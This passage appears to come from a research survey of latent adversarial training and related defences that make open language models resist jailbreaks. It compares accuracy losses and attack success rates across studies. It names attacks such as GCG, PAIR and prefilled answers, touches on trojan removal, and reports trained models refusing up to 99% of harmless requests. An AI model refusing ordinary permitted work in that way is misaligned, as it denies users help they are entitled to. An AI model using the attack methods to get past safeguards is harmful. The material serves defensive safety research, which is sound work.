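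Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score can reflect filters that block a request before or after the model handles it. Latent adversarial training changes only the model's weights. If a developer used it on an open-weight model, the index would measure its effect fairly directly, but in a proprietary model that effect would be hard to separate from that of the filters.

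## How much task accuracy is lost compared with ordinary refusal training?

Sheshadri and colleagues compared two refusal training runs for each of two chat models, using the same data with and without adversarial shifts to the model's internal representations. The shifts lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.6 points in one model and made no measurable difference in the other. Most other studies compare the trained model with the original, so their figures combine any loss from the shifts with any loss from fine-tuning on refusals. Some of these studies found much larger losses on tests that require written answers.

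### The same training with and without shifts

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method on three random seeds. They measured usefulness with MMLU, MT-Bench without its follow-up questions, and a set of harmless requests. Their six attacks were plain harmful requests, PAIR, prefilled answers, AutoPrompt (an older search for disruptive tokens), GCG, and long runs of compliant examples combined with GCG. A StrongREJECT judge based on GPT-4o graded the replies. The table shows averages and standard errors over the three runs, with attack success rates in percent.

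| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilled answer | AutoPrompt | GCG | Examples + GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 46.4 | 6.33 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Refusal training | 45.6 ± 1.2 | 6.32 ± 0.45 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 11.1 ± 5.6 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 10.2 ± 5.1 |
| R2D2 | 44.1 ± 0.1 | 5.69 ± 0.29 | 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.6 ± 0.9 |
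| Embedding shifts only | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 6.22 ± 0.02 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Full LAT | 45.4 ± 0.1 | 5.86 ± 0.07 | 0.0 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 63.8 | 8.39 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 ± 0.0 | 8.36 ± 0.09 | 0.0 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
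| Full LAT | 61.3 ± 0.9 | 8.29 ± 0.13 | 0.0 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 6.8 ± 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |

On Llama 3, refusal training barely changed the MMLU score, while LAT lowered it to 61.3. Refusal training also did slightly better than LAT on MT-Bench and on the share of harmless requests answered (100% against 99.8%). However, LAT halved the success rate of prefilled answers and cut that of GCG by about three-quarters. Its improvement against PAIR is perhaps the most valuable, because refusal training alone had made that attack more successful than it was against the original model.

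The 2.6-point gap on MMLU is almost three times its standard error, but three runs is a very small sample. A t-test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the gap could still be due to chance. However, Yu and colleagues also found a loss when they independently tested the released LAT version of this model, which scored 2.1 points below the original on MMLU.

On Llama 2, LAT and refusal training finished 0.2 points apart on MMLU. LAT scored 0.46 lower on MT-Bench, but the refusal-trained runs varied so much that this difference is about one standard error. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were also trained with different retain losses. Llama 2's training alternated between safety training and ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat conversations, while Llama 3's used a KL penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the penalty, but Llama 3 lost more on MMLU than Llama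 2 did.

In the Llama 2 experiment, most of the protection came from the embedding shifts, and the hidden-layer shifts added little. Including them lowered GCG's success rate from 1.9% to 0.7%, and the other changes in attack success were within the error. MMLU rose by 0.6 points, while MT-Bench fell by 0.36, about five standard errors. There was no embedding-only run on Llama 3 for comparison.

Full LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every measure except AutoPrompt, where 0.6% of attacks succeeded against full LAT and none succeeded against R2D2. Full LAT needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Much of this difference is probably because GCG can test many candidate strings in parallel, which the count of passes doesn't reflect.

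All these attack success rates may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read the replies themselves and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks the judge had marked as successful had failed.

The same paper also compares runs with and without shifts in its work on trojans and unlearning. In the trojan experiments, adding shifts to preference optimisation lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. A Llama 2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books scored 45.6 on MMLU without shifts and 43.9 with them. RMU, a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, pushes the activations that dangerous text produces towards a random vector. Adding shifts to it lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 59.2 to 58.0, and its score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, from 35.8 to 33.7. Each of these drops in the unlearning experiments is more than twice its standard error.

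In one pair, adding the shifts raised accuracy substantially instead. Gradient ascent, which unlearns by making dangerous text less probable, cut Zephyr's MMLU score from 59.9 to 48.0 on its own, but only to 56.6 with the shifts added. So a latent adversary doesn't necessarily lower accuracy further when the method it is added to already lowers it a lot.

### Embedding shifts on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five chat models, and CAPO, the version based on preference optimisation, on most of them. They compared the trained models with the originals on 100 MMLU questions per subject and 40 harmful requests per attack. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then CAT's, then CAPO's.

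| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 38.9 / 38.3 / 37.5 | 5.76 / 4.64 / 4.58 | 70 / 5 / 17.5 | 12.5 / 5 / 0–5 | 27.5 / 15 / 0–12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 69.4 / 67.3 / 67.2 | 8.14 / 7.39 / 7.53 | 25 / 5 / 0 | 12.5 / 2.5 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 / 50.7 / 54.1 | 6.74 / 5.81 / 5.30 | 87.5 / 17.5 / 20 | 65 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 77.5 / 7.5 |
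| Llama-2-7B | 43.2 / 43.0 / – | 6.27 / 6.04 / – | 42.5 / 5 / – | 0 / 0 / – | 10 / 0 / – |
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 / 56.7 / – | 7.28 / 5.51 / – | 75 / 0–5 / – | 60 / 0 / – | 87.5 / 0–10 / – |

The ranges mark places where the paper's main figure and its appendix disagree. For Zephyr, the same usefulness scores also appear under CAT in one and CAPO in the other. The table follows the figure and leaves out CAPO for that model.

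CAT lowered MMLU scores by 0.2 to 3.6 points and MT-Bench scores by 0.23 to 1.77 points on a ten-point scale. The loss can be small on one multiple-choice test and much larger on another. On Gemma, MMLU fell by only 0.6 points, but accuracy on the easy ARC science questions fell from 71.4% to 60.5%.

For Mistral, the comparison between CAPO and CAT depends on the test. CAPO lost almost nothing on MMLU, but it lost 1.44 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.93 for CAT. CAPO resisted PAIR far better than CAT did. Despite its losses on Mistral, CAT gave little protection against PAIR, which still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

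These comparisons don't show how much of the damage comes from the shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without any attack and saw no gain in robustness, so the attack was responsible for the protection, at least in that model. The comparison by Yu and colleagues is more informative about lost accuracy because it includes refusal training. CAT scored at most 1.5 points below refusal training on MMLU and slightly above it on MT-Bench, and ReFAT never scored below refusal training on either test.

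Some of the MT-Bench losses that Xhonneux and colleagues found may therefore come from fine-tuning in general. Their settings may also contribute, since they didn't search widely for good ones and expect that a more careful search alone would improve the trade-off considerably. They also tested a version of CAPO that reduces computation by taking a single large step per attack. It gave similar robustness but lost slightly more usefulness. Even with ten steps, one weight update on Mistral took 3.2 seconds on an A100, compared with about 26 minutes for R2D2, though R2D2's batches were four times as large.

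### Latent training as a baseline for another defence

Assogba and colleagues report the largest accuracy losses. They trained LAT versions of four models to compare with their own defence, CC-Delta, which relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. CC-Delta finds the features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, and shifts them back while the model is writing. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can make it stronger or weaker at any time.

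Assogba and colleagues built the test's 4,848 jailbreak prompts from 12 attacks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, on a scale of 0 to 100. Besides MMLU, they used IFEval, which gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They also had a language model rate the fluency of replies to harmful requests. The table shows each score before and after LAT.

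| Model | Safety | MMLU | IFEval | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

The two kinds of test differ most clearly for Gemma-2-9B, which kept nearly all of its MMLU score but lost two-thirds of its IFEval score. Llama scored 17.4 on IFEval, lower than the 29.4 it got when CC-Delta was so strong that fluency fell to zero. A user would find this Llama model close to useless, yet it still answered 58.7% of MMLU questions correctly.

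LAT probably does not have to do this much damage. The training objective Assogba and colleagues give for it has no retain loss, although they write that they followed the original procedures and data. The objective also uses the unbounded form of the away loss. Either of these could ruin a model in 500 training steps. They also used the same layers and budget for every model, although layer 24 is nearly the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and only a little past the middle of Gemma-2-9B.

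Llama's low fluency score also suggests that something went wrong in that run. LAT trains a model to refuse in clear sentences, so Llama's replies to harmful requests should have been easy to read. LAT raised Qwen's safety by 26 points and lost less than 4 on every measure of usefulness, which is closer to what Sheshadri and colleagues found. But the damage ranged from slight to severe across the four models, even though all had the same training recipe, so LAT will probably need to be tuned again for each new model.

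Whether LAT or CC-Delta does better depends on the model and on how strongly CC-Delta is applied. On Qwen, with settings that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points, CC-Delta scored 70.4 for safety and averaged 79.5 for usefulness. LAT did better on both, with 79.5 for safety and 83.1 for usefulness. On Llama, Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta can match LAT's safety with markedly better usefulness. This claim must rest on CC-Delta's intermediate settings, because the safest setting in their table left average usefulness at 31.2, below LAT's 35.9.

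OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model, did nearly as well on Qwen. This simpler approach raised the safety score to 78.9 without changing the model. It shows no loss of accuracy only because the comparison leaves out harmless requests that the filter would block.

### Random shifts and mixed weights

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained on random shifts instead of searching for the worst one. Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training adds a random vector at a layer where such vectors had previously made the model answer a harmful request, then trains the model to give its original safe reply despite the shift. Random shifts had almost no effect in the earlier toy model, but those shifts were short. Gu and colleagues scale theirs to have the same mean and spread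 as the activation, which makes each shift exactly as long as the activation it is added to.

Training lasts only 20 steps. The program then mixes the trained weights θ_trained with the original weights θ_original:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 0.5$$

Gu and colleagues choose the largest λ that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, within 5 points of the original, so the small loss on that test isn't a finding. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had to set λ to 0.1, which made the final model nine-tenths the original. The average success rate of random-shift attacks on it fell only from 35% to 28%. For two other models, λ could be 0.5, and the average rate fell much further, from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

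GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, is a fairer check because it wasn't used to choose λ. Five of the six models lost between 1 and 5 points on it. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gained 9 points, perhaps because a model without chat training learned from the safe replies to answer questions directly. There was no training run without shifts, so the losses could come from the shifts or just from fine-tuning on a narrow set of refusals.

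### The changes side by side

The table below puts all the results on a scale of 0 to 100, with MT-Bench scores multiplied by ten. The two comparisons with refusal training come from Sheshadri and colleagues, the CAT and CAPO rows from Xhonneux and colleagues, the IFEval rows from Assogba and colleagues, and the GSM8K rows from Gu and colleagues.

| Method and model | Baseline | Retain loss | Multiple-choice test | Written test |
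|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT, Llama-2-7B-chat | Refusal training | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −0.2 | MT-Bench −4.6 |
| LAT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal training | KL penalty | MMLU −2.6 | MT-Bench −0.7 |
| CAT, Gemma 2B | Original model | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −0.6 | MT-Bench −11.2 |
| CAT, Phi-3-Mini | Original model | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −2.1 | MT-Bench −7.5 |
| CAT, Mistral-7B | Original model | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −3.6 | MT-Bench −9.3 |
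| CAT, Llama-2-7B | Original model | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −0.2 | MT-Bench −2.3 |
| CAT, Zephyr-7B | Original model | Fine-tuning on chats | MMLU −3.6 | MT-Bench −17.7 |
| CAPO, Gemma 2B | Original model | None separate | MMLU −1.4 | MT-Bench −11.8 |
| CAPO, Phi-3-Mini | Original model | None separate | MMLU −2.2 | MT-Bench −6.1 |
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | Original model | None separate | MMLU −0.2 | MT-Bench −14.4 |
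| LAT, Gemma-2-2B | Original model | None described | MMLU −0.1 | IFEval −21.1 |
| LAT, Gemma-2-9B | Original model | None described | MMLU −1.7 | IFEval −55.4 |
| LAT, Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | None described | MMLU −9.5 | IFEval −67.1 |
| LAT, Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | None described | MMLU −1.6 | IFEval −3.7 |
| Random shifts, Llama-3.2-3B base | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA −5 | GSM8K −5 |
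| Random shifts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA −4 | GSM8K −1 |
| Random shifts, Qwen2.5-7B base | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA −5 | GSM8K −3 |
| Random shifts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA 0 | GSM8K −4 |
| Random shifts, Llama-3.1-8B base | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA −2 | GSM8K +9 |
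| Random shifts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original model | Weight mixing | CommonsenseQA 0 | GSM8K −3 |

Only Sheshadri and colleagues report errors across training runs. Of their four differences from refusal training, only the 2.6-point difference on MMLU for Llama 3 clearly exceeds its error. The MT-Bench difference for Llama 2 is about the size of its error, and the other two are smaller than their errors.

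For the other studies, the number of questions can be used to estimate a minimum error. Xhonneux and colleagues used 5,700 MMLU questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.9 points. The losses of 3.6 points are about four times this error, and those of 2.1 and 2.2 points on Phi-3-Mini are more than twice it. The smaller losses could be due to chance. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen's loss of 3.7 points could also be due to chance, but the losses of 21 points or more are too large for that. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which can be large. Among the runs of Sheshadri and colleagues, the standard error on MT-Bench ranged from 0.2 to 4.5 points on this scale.

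In 13 of the 14 rows where training searched for a harmful shift, scores fell more on the written test than on the multiple-choice test. Part of the difference arises because a model that guesses every answer gets 25% on MMLU, so a score of 63.9 is only 38.9 points above chance. Correcting for guessing by rescaling 25–100 to 0–100 increases the loss on Llama 3 from 2.6 to 3.5 points. That correction is far too small to explain losses of 50 points on IFEval, or even most of the losses on MT-Bench.

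Still, the direct comparison with refusal training on Llama 3 is the only row that breaks the pattern, since MMLU fell and MT-Bench hardly changed. The rows with the largest losses in written answers use the original model as their baseline, and several have no retain loss. The evidence that the shifts themselves harm written answers more than multiple-choice accuracy is therefore weaker than it first appears from the table.

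### Larger models and longer tasks

The models trained in these four studies all have between two and nine billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to try 70-billion-parameter models but lacked the computing power. A larger model might lose less accuracy, since it has more room to learn the new behaviour without disturbing the old. But it might also need different layers and a different budget, and results already vary a good deal across the small models.

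None of the four studies trained a reasoning model, and none measured accuracy on long documents or on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Small losses could matter much more on these tasks. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 61% of the time. If training lowers the per-step rate to 98%, it finishes 36% of the time. A one-point loss on MMLU doesn't necessarily mean a one-point loss per step, but single-question tests can't rule out such a loss.

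The studies also don't report any developer using the method in a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their trained models, including versions of Llama 2 from which they removed trojans. They also set up a public chat demo, which they describe as a test of one technique against its baselines rather than a product. A commercial developer would probably combine LAT with other safety training and filters, and could then choose a smaller budget and lose less accuracy than if it relied on LAT alone.

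## Do the trained models refuse harmless requests?

How often models refuse harmless requests after latent adversarial training (LAT) varies widely between studies. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and the LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 99.8% of them. Merzouk and colleagues trained a LAT version of Qwen3-8B that refused 99% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, compared with 53% for the original model.

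### Comparing the measurements

Other groups got results in between. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 130 prompts from the full OR-Bench. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) tested LAT versions of two Llama models on harmless requests from HarmBench and reported one figure for OR-Bench-Hard-1K. The last column of the table shows the factor by which training multiplied the odds of refusal (the number of requests refused for each one answered).

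| Tested by | Base model | Harmless prompts | Original refused | LAT model refused | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Written by GPT-4 | 0% | 0.2% | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Written by GPT-4 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 from XSTest | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Le and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | From HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 9 |
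| Le and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | From HarmBench | 22% | 87% | 24 |
| Yi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 130 from OR-Bench | 10.0% | 44.6% | 7 |
| Le and colleagues | Not named | OR-Bench-Hard-1K | – | 99.6% | – |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | OR-Bench-Hard-1K | 53% | 99% | 90 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. The original Llama 3 answered every one of GPT-4's requests, so they were probably too obviously harmless to reveal a moderate increase in caution. OR-Bench-Hard-1K contains only safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected. The choice of prompts also matters for defences that leave the weights unchanged. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add text to the user's prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO. Both refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions on average, but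 they raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

Differences in prompts can't explain all of the variation, though. The last column ranges from 0.7 to about 90, but it would be roughly constant if training always multiplied the odds of refusal by about the same factor. This correction for the prompts is crude, since training may affect borderline prompts more than others. But results also conflict when the base model and the test are the same. On XSTest, LAT versions of Llama 3 answered 20.8% of harmless prompts in Muhamed and colleagues' tests and 98.0% in Yu and colleagues' tests.

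How researchers detect refusals may explain part of that conflict. Yu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three existing judges trained to assess whether a reply is harmful. A safety classifier can miss a refusal to explain how to kill weeds, because the refusal is itself safe. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection, and when they tried such a classifier on their fine-tuned Gemma models, it usually found less over-refusal than a search for refusal phrases did. Yu and colleagues' judges did detect some refusals, however, since R2D2's measured compliance was 90.2%.

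Sheshadri and colleagues identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues cite a check on XSTest in which this method came close to the judgment of three human annotators. Merzouk and colleagues and Yi and colleagues instead used a language model that also counts indirect refusals, which decline the question but offer something else. This broader definition also raises the original models' refusal rates, so it can't explain most of the difference between 53% and 99%.

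The retain loss also differs, since Merzouk and colleagues followed each LAT step with fine-tuning on harmless data instead of adding a KL penalty. But Sheshadri and colleagues also used fine-tuning for Llama 2, and that model refused only 3.8% of their harmless requests. Their refusal-trained models refused 6.4% on average, though the difference is within the error.

The three lowest figures all come from models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained, since Yu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri's team had released. Sheshadri's team found that this model would answer a supposed history student who asked about Molotov cocktails and how to make one, so it doesn't refuse every alarming question. The LAT version of Llama 2 that Le and colleagues tested differs greatly from the version Sheshadri's team trained. It scored 2.38 on the opening questions of MT-Bench, compared with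 5.86 for the original. Le and colleagues associate their LAT baseline with a long system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content, which may have made it refuse more.

So the 99.8% figure is little evidence of how the model handles sensitive requests, and the 99% refusal rate may be due as much to one training run as to the method. Merzouk and colleagues tuned their own method on Qwen3-8B, and LAT might need as much tuning to do well on that model.

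### Training on personality statements

Merzouk and colleagues ran their LAT model as a baseline for Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), the variant that trains on 66 personality statements. The statements come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection that psychologists use in questionnaires. They concern conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and none mentions bombs, drugs or hacking. A model's representation of decent character may overlap with its tendency to avoid harm, in which case making that representation hard to disturb would also protect the tendency.

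The main version uses only undesirable statements. For "I insult people", the desired reply is "I do not agree with this statement" and the undesired reply is agreement. A training step works as in targeted LAT, except that a system prompt before each statement presents the task as a personality questionnaire. The adversary searches for shifts that make the model agree, and the program then updates the weights to make the model disagree.

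Without a retain loss, only stopping early protects the model's other abilities. After 30 steps on Qwen3-8B, direct requests and five jailbreaks mostly had success rates at or near zero, averaged over eight runs. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed little or not at all. LAT needed 100 steps to cut the success rate of direct requests to about 5%, but its steps involve different data and extra fine-tuning, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

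Merzouk and colleagues then applied the same settings to two other models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LPA did about as well as LAT against jailbreaks and somewhat worse against direct requests. On Mistral-7B, which starts out much less safe, eight steps cut attack success by 82% on average. The table below shows the Mistral results and Le and colleagues' results for an earlier version of LPA, all as percentages. TAP is an attack like PAIR that explores several rewritten requests at once.

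| Model and training | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 79 | 78 | 81 | 74 | 73 | 68 | 61 | – | – |
| LPA, 8 steps | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 17 | 61 | – | – |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 17 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 26 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 99 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 92 |
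| CAT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 26 | 19 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 92 |
| Early LPA | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 99 |
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 3 | 40 | 7 | 17 | 15 | 21 | 46.4 | 24.4 | 78 |
| LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 43.8 | 7.7 | 13 |
| CAT | 9 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 37 | 34 | 45.4 | 22.4 | 67 |
| Early LPA | 3 | 34 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 20 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 79 |

The early version worked well on Llama 3 but did very little for Llama 2, where GCG still succeeded 34% of the time. Longer training reduced this to 16%, but the model then answered only 60% of the harmless requests. LAT made Llama 2 almost invulnerable to attack, but the model refused 87% of harmless requests in these tests. Its MMLU score still fell by less than three points.

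The Mistral model kept its scores on several multiple-choice tests but fell from 68% to 59% on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. The paper calls this loss modest, but it may matter more than that suggests because the test is close to what a language model does all the time. PAIR attacks succeeded only a third as often after training, but a third of plain harmful requests still got a harmful answer.

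Merzouk and colleagues say that LPA used 75 times fewer training examples than LAT. They compare their 66 statements with LAT's 4,947 harmful requests and leave out the 165,297 harmless prompts that LAT used to preserve usefulness. Counting those, LPA used about 2,600 times fewer. They also write that LAT's harmful requests came from HarmBench, although Sheshadri and colleagues generated theirs from examples in AdvBench. If the LAT baseline was trained on the requests based on AdvBench, it had less of an advantage on HarmBench than Merzouk and colleagues suggest.

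### Is LPA just teaching refusal?

Training a model to disagree with unpleasant statements may simply make it more likely to refuse requests. LPA refused 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, compared with 53% for the original Qwen model and 99% for LAT. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that LPA's safety can't come only from a general increase in refusals, but they acknowledge that the 13-point increase over Qwen is a real loss. The original model answered only 47% of the prompts, and LPA answered over a quarter fewer than that.

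For the earlier version, however, Le and colleagues report that LPA refused 97.3% of the same prompts and LAT 99.6%. They call LPA better calibrated, but a user would hardly notice the difference between 27 answers per thousand prompts and 4. Part of the change between versions may be due to the different base models or to the earlier version's training on 45 desirable and 21 undesirable statements instead of undesirable ones alone. Without a figure for the original model, we can't tell how many refusals LPA added.

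The comparison between 66% and 99% also depends on whether the two Qwen models were equally safe, and the paper gives two different accounts of this. According to the main text, the researchers stopped LAT training when usefulness began to fall, which left the model more vulnerable to attack than in the original LAT paper. According to the appendix, the same checkpoints had matched safety on HarmBench. Both can be true only if "matched" means roughly similar. The mismatch probably doesn't exaggerate LPA's advantage, because training the LAT model until it was equally safe would be unlikely to make it refuse less. Still, the LAT model refused nearly all these harmless prompts and remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. In one example, it gave instructions for making fentanyl in response to a disguised request.

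The LAT checkpoint answered only about one in a hundred of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, even though its scores on ordinary accuracy tests had not dropped. This is the clearest case so far of such tests failing to detect a loss that users would notice.

LPA doesn't depend on the sentence in the questionnaire's system prompt that tells the model it may decline to answer by saying that it can't comply. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained, direct requests succeeded 4% of the time and the model remained useful. Depending on the sentence could have undermined the claim that LPA needs no training on refusals.

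They also varied the statements. For each variant they took the checkpoint at which direct requests succeeded at most 5% of the time and compared scores on a short version of MMLU:

- undesirable statements only, which is the main method;
- desirable statements only, or desirable and undesirable ones together;
- the right statements with the replies reversed or shuffled;
- statements about unrelated traits, such as artistic interests;
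- all 3,767 statements in the collection.

The main method preserved at least 19% more of the model's usefulness than any alternative. Several alternatives, including the reversed and irrelevant statements, also eventually reached low attack success, but they severely damaged the model. Enough latent adversarial training on almost anything seems to stop a model from giving harmful answers, perhaps because it stops the model from giving good answers of any kind. The choice of statements mainly affected how much of the model's usefulness survived. On Llama 3, however, Le and colleagues found that training with reversed replies raised TAP's success rate from 26% to 38%.

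Merzouk and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with bad traits requires a narrow change inside the model, while agreeing with good ones requires many changes that interfere with its abilities. They stress that this is an interpretation and propose testing it by comparing the direction that LPA learns with the refusal direction. If the two are nearly the same, LPA may be an indirect form of refusal training.

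Raising the shift size ε above 1 added little protection. When the adversary could use only one layer, shifts at layers 8 to 16 had the largest effect. The researchers acknowledge that they tried no larger models and built no attack aimed specifically at the questionnaire framing. Language models judged some of the results, including the refusal rates, so Merzouk and colleagues put more weight on the gap between 66% and 99% than on either number.

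### Why harmless requests start to look harmful

Yi and colleagues looked for the cause of over-refusal inside the model, then tried to reduce it directly. They plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In the deeper layers of the original model, the activations for requests that only sounded harmful were mostly near those for ordinary requests. After the model was trained with refusal features removed, they had moved into the space between those for ordinary requests and those for harmful ones.

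A likely reason for these refusals is that training pushes the model's representations of harmful and ordinary requests apart. A question about how poisons work shares much of its vocabulary with a request to poison someone, so training that moves the harmful request will tend to move the harmless question part of the way too. The plots show only two of thousands of dimensions, so they illustrate this explanation more than they prove it.

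The method that Yi and colleagues built on this finding, LATPC, has a training stage and a correction that operates while the model answers. The training stage resembles ReFAT but removes only part of the refusal direction. At each layer, let D_i be the difference between the activations of the harmful and harmless requests in pair i. The refusal direction D̄ is the average of these differences over N pairs. For each coordinate k, the program also computes their variance:

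$$v_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(D_{i,k}-\bar D_k\bigr)^2$$

It keeps the 30% of coordinates with the lowest variance, on the reasoning that they separate harmful from harmless requests most consistently. A mask M equals 1 for those coordinates and 0 for the rest. The program then changes the activation h of each harmful request to

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\, M \odot \bar D, \qquad \lambda = 0.6$$

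where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the mean difference is (4, 3, −2) and the second coordinate varies too much to keep. The program subtracts 0.6 × (4, 0, −2), so an activation of (5, 2, −1) becomes (2.6, 2, 0.2). The model learns to refuse from this altered state. The selection rule has a weakness, because a coordinate can also have low variance simply because its values are always small.

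### Correcting the error at answering time

For the second stage, Yi and colleagues train a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish alarming but harmless requests from ordinary ones. The classifier gives the probability P = sigmoid(W·h + b) that a request is of the alarming kind, where the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If P exceeds a small threshold P_0, the program moves the activation just far enough to bring it down to the threshold:

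$$h \leftarrow h + \delta\,\frac{W}{\|W\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - W\cdot h - b}{\|W\|}$$

For example, suppose W has length 1 and W·h + b = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. If P_0 = 0.01, the target for W·h + b is about −4.6, so the program moves the activation 6.6 units in the direction opposite to W. The later layers then receive an activation that resembles one from an ordinary request.

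The next table shows the percentage of the 130 OR-Bench prompts that each model refused.

| Base model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT | LATPC, no correction | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 18.6 | 29.2 | 52.3 | 26.2 or 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 49.2 | 45.7 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 48.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.0 | – | 29.7 |

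The correction lowered refusals of harmless requests by 15 to 38 percentage points, but every model still refused more than its original version did. For Llama with the correction, the paper reports a refusal rate of 26.2% in its main results and 36.2% in its test of the correction. LATPC refuses less often than ReFAT at the first rate but more often at the second. Both rates are below the 44.6% for targeted LAT, which was about as resistant as LATPC to attacks on HarmBench.

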